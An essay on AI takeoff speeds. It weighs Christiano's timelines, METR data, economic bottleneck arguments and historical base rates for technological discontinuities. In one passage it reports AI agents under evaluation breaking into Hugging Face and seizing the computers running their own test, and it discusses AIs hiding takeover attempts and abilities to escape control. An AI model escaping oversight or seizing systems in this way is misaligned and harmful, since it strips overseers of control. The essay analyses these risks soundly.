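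Christiano's timelines have changed a great deal. In an earlier interview, also titled *Paul Christiano* (Patel), Patel described his timelines for advanced AI as relatively modest, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that as recently as September he put catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. It also reports that his estimate for a sustained acceleration of AI progress rose from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on evidence he had low confidence in. When someone's estimate of a disaster roughly doubles in two months, the exact figure deserves little weight, and the direction of the change is more informative.

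Christiano gave several reasons to expect continuous and very fast progress. One was the result of a test from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that uses jobs which take freelance workers about ten hours. AI systems could complete about 40% of the jobs acceptably by November, up from under 2% a year earlier. If each job had 100 steps and any mistake ruined it, a fourfold cut in errors per step, from about 3.8% to 0.9%, would produce this rise. That is fast for one year but much less dramatic than the change in finished jobs.

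He also said that AI had brought more progress in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. BetaKit (2026) reports that he then asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar month. He thinks it could, because the two fields are much alike and AI companies are investing heavily in automating their own research. However, he thinks machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. The comparison with a decade is hard to assess without a measure of mathematical progress. Taken literally, it would make October a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. But results that researchers release in the same month may come from abilities that developed over a longer period. He also said that METR had reached a conclusion similar to his own in its study of private data at Anthropic.

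His account of how it would happen has hardly changed. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described something very close to it in 2016. He still expects AI to do a growing share of AI research, which puts more and better labour into the next system. None of these steps needs a missing insight or a last component. In his second lecture he extended the progress made since 2018 by another four years and arrived at billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He said there was no evidence that progress would slow within that time, even without any acceleration from AI research.

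Mowshowitz agrees that people should expect superintelligence sooner than they did, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he criticises those who now treat its arrival in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. He also asks why a report from three METR researchers changed so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. In *AI #194* he attributes part of the shift to people catching up with evidence they should have used earlier. If he is right, part of that autumn's sudden change in forecasts came from forecasters updating late, and progress changed less abruptly than opinion did.

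### How much warning continuity gives

Progress can be continuous and still very fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares Davidson's forecast to Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. Davidson's central estimate is about three years from 20% automation to full automation, and he expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. The forecast contains no jump, but many governments would need most of those four years to pass and enforce a single law.

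Continuity means that a slightly weaker AI will exist before a dangerous one, but how long before depends on the rate of progress. METR's latest figures show a time horizon of one work week that doubles every 3.6 months. If that trend continues and a regulator needs two years to write a rule, the horizon will be about a hundred work weeks when the rule takes effect. If the doubling time is half as long, the horizon will be about ten thousand work weeks, or roughly two centuries of work for one person. The regulator would be writing rules for systems that were long out of date, even though every measurement had followed a smooth curve.

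People may also fail to recognise the early part of the curve. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but which researchers can measure only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the proportionally equal rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Only someone who already had the right measure would have predicted the second rise.

Still, continuous progress has advantages. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level and learn from their failures, and governments can react to effects that have already happened. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. But the agents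 did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take full control. The incident supports his view that weaker versions of a takeover attempt come first, and it weakens Yudkowsky's argument that AI systems would hide such behaviour until they were sure of success.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for a takeoff that is slow as well as continuous. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* also argues that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well, though not clearly safer in every respect. In a slow takeoff, AI would cause huge economic and social changes before it became capable of catastrophe, so governments would have to deal with the greatest danger during that upheaval.

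A warning is also less useful if few people can see it or act on it. Christiano complained in Toronto that the companies hold the most important information about their own progress. He told Patel that their methods of assessing risk are probably not mature enough to notice when things begin to go wrong. Even a company that noticed in time might find it hard to stop. He thinks its security is too weak to keep others from stealing a powerful system or the techniques for building it, and a thief would have no reason to respect the delay. He therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their models and research secrets.

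## The case that bottlenecks will keep change slow

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of technology in a few years can come true only if experiments, factories and laws keep up with the research. Many people who study how technology spreads think these will be too slow. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades, even if AI models keep improving.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that products, habits and institutions change much more slowly than AI models do. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how tasks in an economy depend on one another. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also used to expect broad automation to take decades, but now expects it sooner.

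### From a new method to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers improve the methods, developers build products with them, early users work out what the products are good for, and organisations and laws eventually change to fit. In software, better language models led to coding agents, and programmers have since developed more careful ways of working with them. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the last stage takes decades and has not really started even in software. He speculated that it might end there with companies writing their own programs instead of buying the same ones as everyone else.

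Each stage has its own speed limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that an AI agent will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work inside organisations. Few customers want to put up with mistakes such as a wrong flight booking while an agent learns. He thinks this is why tools that write research reports have been more useful than tools that shop, since a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a bad purchase costs money.

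Other limits have little to do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm from the delay. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back, because earlier software had already made them quick. Some gains also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read and the verdict comes no sooner.

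Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood the essay, which predicts gradual effects even if capability keeps rising quickly. So the rapid progress of 2026 does not refute their view. They accept that this makes it hard to test by watching AI models, and would rather measure how people use AI.

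They acknowledge in a newsletter footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which they then thought was nowhere close. By July 2026 Narayanan was telling his audience to take that possibility seriously, though he was not very worried about it. He said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past.

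### Why slow tasks hold back the rest

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that people now have on their desks about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such slow steps weak links. His usual illustration of a weak link is the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, after which the shuttle broke apart.

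Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 equally demanding tasks, with one worker on each, and every unit of output requires all 100 tasks. AI then learns to do 50 of the tasks for free and without limit. If the 50 displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, output doesn't rise, because those tasks get done no faster. If they do move, each remaining task has two workers and output doubles, but it can't rise further, however much the AI produces.

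In this simple economy, output rises to 1 ÷ (the share of work that still needs people) times its old level.

| Share of work that AI does for free | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 98% | 50 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Going from 98% to 99% automation doubles output, just as the first 50% did. Most of the gain therefore comes at the end, after AI has taken over nearly everything. Jones makes the same point about a single industry. According to a summary by Recall, he said in a talk that an infinite amount of software would make the economy only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of output.

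Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a fuller model in which producers can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, but only to a small degree. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can do this, to 0.2, where zero means no substitution is possible. In the example above, an elasticity of 0.2 would raise output to about 2.4 times its old level instead of 2, which makes little difference to the conclusion. They also fit their model to American data and find, according to the Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), that automation accounts for around half of past growth.

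Jones and Tonetti's growth forecasts are very low. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that output in their simulations is 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti marked their January draft as very preliminary and warned that the numbers would change.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts the historical rate in the model at about 2% a year. If 2% of the remaining work became free each year in the simple economy above, half would be free after 34 years and output would have doubled, which is ordinary growth of about 2% a year. At 20% a year, the same doubling would take about three years, even though the weak links would be just as essential.

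Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and probably expects AI to be less general than it will be. This objection is serious because people have mostly had to design a machine or program for each kind of task, which helps explain why many awkward tasks remain unautomated. An AI that could learn a new job as a person does would not need a separate invention for each one. The historical rate is a good guide if AI keeps improving unevenly, but not if it becomes able to learn almost anything.

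Even if weak links delay the benefits of AI, Jones thinks they may speed up the risks. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI can run either. In the example economy, an attacker who halved the work done on a single task would halve total output until other workers moved to that task.

### How long people take to adopt a technology

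Electricity is the usual precedent. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises his figures. In 1899, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened, electricity lit only 3% of American homes and drove less than 5% of factory machinery. Productivity growth sped up by about five percentage points in the 1920s, about forty years after the stations opened.

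Factory owners were slow to benefit from electricity because they first used it as a replacement for steam. A steam factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing it with an electric motor changed little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Narayanan adds that they had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers. He expects companies to go through a similar process with AI.

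Most claims that AI is spreading unusually fast are based on how many people have access to it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. People can also have access to AI without using it much. In a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if people got twice as much done in those hours, total output would rise by at most 3.5%. In medicine, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

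These figures come from before the current models, so they are better evidence of how adoption begins than of how far it has gone. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples shows that adoption can also speed up suddenly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. OpenAI then made GPT-5 switch to such a model automatically when a question seemed to need it, and use rose dramatically without anyone having to learn anything new. Changing how a hospital makes decisions will take longer, but people may adopt some uses of AI because their existing software starts to include them.

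In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the delay between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. The personal computer took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, but he thinks AI has so far spread faster than the PC did in nearly every way.

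AI might also do some of the work of adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI could write a company's new procedures, connect its old software and train its staff. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that adoption will be slow and that progress has strict speed limits. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* replies to this kind of argument that someone still has to get through the court cases, regulation and political opposition, and that appeals to competitive pressure don't make these go away. A company that used AI to prepare its case in an afternoon would still have to wait for a court to hear it.

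### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil is often counted among those who expect slow change. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he had earlier put his median date for American economic growth above 5% a year at 2055 to 2060. He had seen AI make slow progress in common sense, independent action and routine physical work, and suspected that these were harder than mathematics or programming. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expected full automation of remote work to take about another thirty years.

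By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He gave this estimate around the time of a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, says they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put this at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave 10–20% over the next three years.

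Erdil mainly doubted that AI systems could keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed outside data, through enough rounds to produce about ten years of progress in six months. Slow adoption was not his main reason. He said the evidence was not strong enough for high confidence. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would become fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

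Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed. Both thought their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either was high enough for society to need a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. They disagreed about what to do now. Erdil thought it was too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially.

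Probabilities of 20% and 50% are fairly close when expressed as odds, which are one to four and one to one. If Erdil saw evidence that was four times as likely in a world heading for an intelligence explosion as in one that was not, he should move from 20% to 50%. A single surprising year of AI research could provide that evidence. His forecast also shows why a median is a poor summary of someone's view. His median date for full automation is 2040, yet he gives a substantial chance to extreme change before the end of the decade.

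Their predictions for 2027 should be easier to check. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, while Erdil expected AI that could beat any video game on Steam, an online game store, and control robots doing simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

### Progress inside the laboratories

Cotra replies to Narayanan that AI could become extremely powerful before most of the economy has adopted it. She worries that companies will use their best systems almost entirely to develop better ones, so that the effects would build up inside a few companies over a few years and then reach everyone else at once. Narayanan's argument is about how long AI takes to reach the last hospital or law firm, where the most cautious adopters set the pace. Cotra wants to know where the first explosive consequences will happen, and criminals or a company automating its own research can act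 without waiting for cautious adopters.

Narayanan argued that whatever happens inside AI companies, the effect on the rest of the world will be gradual. He and Kapoor also think the outside world limits how quickly companies can build powerful AI, as well as sell it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the disagreement to this point. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes out of a fairly isolated laboratory, whereas in *AI as Normal Technology*, researchers need to learn from real use before they can make the next advance, so slow adoption would eventually slow the laboratories too.

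Patel defended the possibility of progress in isolation in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He conceded that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 still can't do his video editor's job. But he argued that an AI doesn't need to be good at most jobs to be good at AI research. He said that if such AIs compressed the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, the resulting AI would be much better at everything else as well.

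One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone must first define what counts as progress, and that an AI will learn to score well on a badly chosen measure without becoming more capable. Patel replied that AI research has many measures that a computer can check. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argued that improvements on narrow tasks often apply widely. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text, and it turned out to work for images too.

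Wu had also said that progress depends on good data. Patel agreed, and described a study he had commissioned that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate artificial examples. This work required knowledge of machine learning, not of medicine or law, so an AI that could do the researchers' job could keep improving the data without help from outside the laboratory.

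This is a good answer for pre-training, but it leaves out much of what Narayanan means by learning from use. Public datasets don't show how a company would teach a model to manage a building site or calm a frightened patient, tasks where the feedback comes from events that may take months. The evaluations that METR's staff found useless in November are evidence for Wu's objection, because designing a good test is part of AI research. Naam's data on work inside AI companies also suggest that progress on real research is slower than benchmarks imply.

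Evidence of transfer between tasks could settle some of this disagreement. Narayanan told Cotra that if training on games significantly improved performance on more open-ended tasks, it would count strongly against his speed limit. The outcome Erdil predicts for Steam would be a start only if the same system also got better at work nobody had trained it to do.

Recent evidence from inside Anthropic favours Cotra, with some reservations. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to confidential research, interviews and unreleased models, found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that could slow progress over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) notes that some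 researchers doubt the study's rigour, partly because Anthropic removed so much from the public version. Friction within the laboratories could also make progress closer to linear than exponential, as Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts.

Cotra had asked Narayanan to imagine that this kind of access to AI companies showed them rapidly letting AI lead teams, decide what to buy and move large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. METR's findings fall short of that, since they show AI speeding up research that people still direct.

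Some risks depend little on whether bottlenecks keep change slow. Nobody had to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break into Hugging Face in July. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute post by the essay's defenders, separates their case for slow effects on jobs from their case about misuse, and says that many readers accept only the first. They want society to build many layers of defence against misuse. Narayanan told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and should let weaker models spread so that defences improve along with them.

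That plan works only if people outside the company get to use the weaker models. A company might keep several generations of AI to itself while it automates its research. Hospitals, banks and governments would then have had no practice with any of them. The more slowly these institutions adopt the AI already on sale, the less prepared they will be for the next models.

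## How often technologies have jumped

Yudkowsky and Christiano both argue from past inventions, but a few examples can't show how common jumps are. That requires a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. AI Impacts tried to find one in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it extended until 2020. Its researchers measured progress in ships, bridges, explosives, cotton gins and many other things, and counted how often progress ran far ahead of its earlier trend.

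### How AI Impacts measured jumps

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched online for abrupt-looking graphs and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. They then looked for historical data on some measure of each technology, such as the length of the longest bridge span. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data, and about fifty remain unexamined or unfinished. The rest gave 38 trends in about 21 areas, though AI Impacts has also reported the number as 37.

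For each new record, the researchers estimated how fast progress had been until then. AI Impacts explains that when it was unclear whether the earlier trend was exponential or linear, they leaned towards exponential. They used the average rate between two earlier records, choosing the starting record by judgement so that they could leave out a long flat period before progress picked up. They kept the old rate after a single jump and started a new trend only after two fast advances in a row.

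Superconductors show how the calculation works. They carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. By 1986 the warmest known superconductor worked at around 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero), and the record had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7 raised the record to over 90 kelvin. A gain of 60 degrees would have taken 146 years at the old rate. It took one year, so the discontinuity is about 145 years, close to AI Impacts' figure of 140.

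AI Impacts found ten events that caused large, robust jumps, each of more than a century.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
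| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

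Another 53 events caused smaller or less robust jumps. Five were clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. The other 48 were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess at the earlier trend, but that trend was too noisy or sparse for the jumps to be very surprising.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had one about every thousand years, and these jumps made up 14% of the progress in the data. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

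### Why these technologies jumped

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first transatlantic cable carried a 98-word message in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates the jump for a message of 140 characters, a somewhat arbitrary length. A message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after six weeks. Its replacement in 1866 was much faster and produced another jump, equal to over a thousand years of progress at the previous rate.

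Telegraphs already worked on land, but they couldn't improve communication between the continents until a cable crossed the ocean. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic depended on a similar threshold. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. But aeroplanes could not yet fly the 1,600 miles required, and they kept getting faster while their range improved, so the one that crossed in 1919 was about four times as fast as the ships.

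Yudkowsky's argument about a threshold of generality depends on this pattern. The pattern also suggests how to get some warning of a jump. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles produced, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and any rocket that could cross an ocean had to travel far faster than an aeroplane.

The power of explosives jumped with nuclear weapons because they used a new source of energy. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump to the huge gap in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions, rather than to the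 threshold for a chain reaction. Christiano makes the same point in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, and adds that the chain reaction makes it hard to build a cheaper bomb by accepting a weaker one.

The role of money is harder to judge. The United States spent about 1% of a year's GDP on the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs. Grace (2015) asks whether the spending caused the jump or the prospect of a jump attracted the spending. Most physicists did not think such a bomb was plausible until about 1939, and if it was clear that only a huge project would work, nobody had a reason to spend a little each year.

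The *Great Eastern*, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, is a clearer case of one project causing a jump. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, because somebody was willing to pay for a size that the market did not want. It never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for some forty years.

AI Impacts sees no clear jump in value for money because nuclear bombs were expensive. It estimates that an additional bomb in the 1940s cost about $16,800 in 2014 dollars for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the cost of a conventional bomb's other parts. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people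 care about most, since they search hard for small improvements.

Christiano estimates that the atomic bomb took about four years to build and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives. He guesses that a four-year lead would have been enough for one country to dominate the rest. Commenters on his post object that the United States had such a lead over the Soviet Union, from July 1945 to August 1949, but it had too few bombs, and its bombers were slow and easy to shoot down. One adds that AI differs in this respect, because developers can copy software as soon as they have written it.

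### How much the researchers' choices matter

The 32% figure is too high for technologies in general because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, and it treats the figure as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

Whether a technology jumped also depends on what is measured. The telegraph made the speed of short messages across the Atlantic jump twice in eight years. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) looks at how much information people could send multiplied by how far, and finds no jump between 1840 and 2015 equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts warns that this analysis contains uncorrected errors, though it thinks the conclusion probably still holds.

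Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are useful but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Of the 16 trends in product features, 13 had a jump of at least ten years, and 11 had one of at least a century. Of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as the effectiveness of a treatment for syphilis, two had a jump and none had a large one. These counts include jumps that were not robust.

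A jump can look much smaller when measured against a different curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Superconductors show how much the period matters too. After 1987 the record temperature rose by about 5.7 degrees a year. At that rate, a gain of 60 degrees in one year would be a discontinuity of about nine and a half years, too small for AI Impacts to count. Nobody could have known the new rate in advance, but the example shows that a jump may start a faster trend. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs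 checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be reason to expect more fast progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old rate.

### Sempere's survey

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to choose technologies without regard to whether they had jumped. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, assuming that its editors had not been thinking about jumps. He then read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had jumped. This let him include technologies without good data, but it made the results depend on his judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps would lead him to see too many.

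He found that 19 of the technologies had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the technologies), including those in aviation, radar and printing. He guessed that only a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump. That would be four technologies, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%.

Sempere's yearly rate of big jumps is about 1%, ten times AI Impacts' 0.1%, mainly because he starts counting later. The average wait from a technology's first mention to its first big jump was 1,055 years, which gives about 0.1% a year. But that count includes many centuries when people were making aluminium compounds and dreaming of flight, and big jumps hardly ever happened. Sempere therefore left out printing, which jumped in 1450, and started counting in 1750, or when the technology began if that was later. The average wait fell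 to 88 years, or slightly over 1% a year.

That 1% also applies only to technologies that did jump, so it overstates the chance for technologies in general. Sempere rounds the share of technologies with a large, robust jump up to 10%, and 10% of 1% is 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The two figures match partly by luck, because AI Impacts counted many ancient years with few jumps, which lowers its rate, but also chose trends that looked likely to jump, which raises it.

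### Which class AI belongs to

The base rate for AI depends on which of these cases it most resembles.

| Class of cases | How often a jump of a century or more occurred |
|---|---|
| Trends in the AI Impacts data, in a given year | 0.1% |
| Technologies on a general list, at any time (Sempere) | 8% |
| Trends that researchers expected to contain jumps | 32% |
| Features of products, including unclear trends | 69% |
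| Measures of how well products do their job, including unclear trends | 0 of 6 |
| AI performance up to 2018 | 0 of 2 |

The yearly rate implies about a 1% chance of a large jump in ten years. The higher percentages cover much longer periods, so a forecaster can't use them for the next decade without adjustment. There is some reason to apply the 32% to AI, since AI Impacts drew its sample from technologies that people suspected of jumping, and many people suspect that AI will jump.

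The two AI trends were the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the errors programs made when labelling images. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the image-labelling trend, which was two years long. Two cases are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

Different AI abilities can belong in different classes, depending on what developers are trying to improve. Customers pay for programming ability, so it resembles the measures of how well a product does its job, which rarely made large jumps. Nobody is trying to sell the ability to escape control, so it is more like the altitude of the Paris Gun's shells, which went 25 miles up because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. If the pattern in AI Impacts' data carries over to AI, dangerous abilities are more likely to jump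 than the ones customers pay for.

Sempere gave AI a 30% chance of making a large, robust jump and, if it was going to make one, about a 2% chance of doing so each year. Together these come to about 5.5% over ten years, several times the general rate. He said he had not reached these numbers in a principled way and they might apply only while people do the research. One of his reasons for the estimate was that the language model GPT-3 might already have been a jump. People who replied to his survey disputed this, because GPT-3 had improved about as much as expected from earlier models, given its size.

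Another reply considered a secret government project that spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Developers were then increasing computing power so quickly that spending ten thousand times as much would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead. A very large project could therefore surprise everyone without coming near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

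### The same test on recent AI measures

METR's time horizon is easy to check for jumps because it has a clear exponential trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's November 2026 update put recent models at about one work week, or 40 hours. That is 1.7 doublings, or seven months of progress at the earlier pace of one doubling every four months. Even if the whole gain had come overnight, the discontinuity would have been only seven months. METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, but that could hardly have hidden a jump of ten years.

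The Center for AI Safety's test on freelance jobs, where success rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year, is a less clear case. AI Impacts would not calculate a discontinuity without at least two earlier results. If success had been rising by 2 percentage points a year, the gain of 38 points would equal 19 years of progress in one, a discontinuity of 18 years. But for jobs of 100 steps, the same rise would imply a fourfold cut in errors per step. If errors had been halving every year, that would be two years of progress in one, a discontinuity of one year.

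Many of the older jumps multiplied the previous record by only a modest amount. The first non-stop transatlantic flight was about four times as fast as the ships, the *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as earlier vessels, and YBa2Cu3O7 tripled the record temperature for superconductivity. These gains equalled centuries of progress because the earlier trends were slow. At a doubling every four months, the AI time horizon grows fivefold in a little over nine months without any jump.

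One person who replied to Sempere thinks the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is almost useless for judging AI risk, because with enough work in the archives, someone can find a smooth curve behind nearly any event. They suggest asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have improved steadily for centuries, but the Aztecs had no chance to follow the trend before the ships arrived.

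## Whether reasoning from physical inertia applies to technologies

Physics can sometimes show that a particular jump is impossible, which a base rate can't do even if it shows that jumps are rare. For example, a loaded oil tanker at full speed cannot stop within its own length, and an engineer who knows its mass and the force of its engines can calculate the shortest distance it needs. This works because the tanker's inertia is a measured property. The "inertia" of a technology may only mean that change has been slow so far, yet people often cite the great inertia of the energy system or the economy to conclude that any scenario in which it changes within a few years must be wrong.

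### How fast the planet can warm

The climate is a good example of inertia that lets us reject a scenario. The simplest model of global warming is one equation:

C × dT/dt = F − bT

T is how far the planet has warmed above its earlier balance, and dT/dt is how fast it is warming. F, the forcing, is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, and b is how much more for each degree. C is the heat capacity, the heat needed to warm the planet by one degree. The equation applies the conservation of energy, so heat that comes in and doesn't leave must warm something. While T and b are positive, the term bT can only slow the warming, so the rate can't exceed F/C.

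Most of the climate system's heat capacity is in the ocean. Jeevanjee (2018), in *The physics of climate change*, divides the ocean into an upper layer about 100 metres deep, which responds to a change in forcing within about six years, and a deep ocean, which takes about 600 years. Over a single year, only the upper layer has time to warm much. *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo* (2024) uses a heat capacity of 7.3 watt-years per square metre per degree for this layer, so one extra watt per square metre would take 7.3 years to warm it by 1°C. By 2025, human activity had added about 3.1 watts per square metre since 1750. Dividing 3.1 by 7.3 gives a maximum warming rate of about 0.42°C a year.

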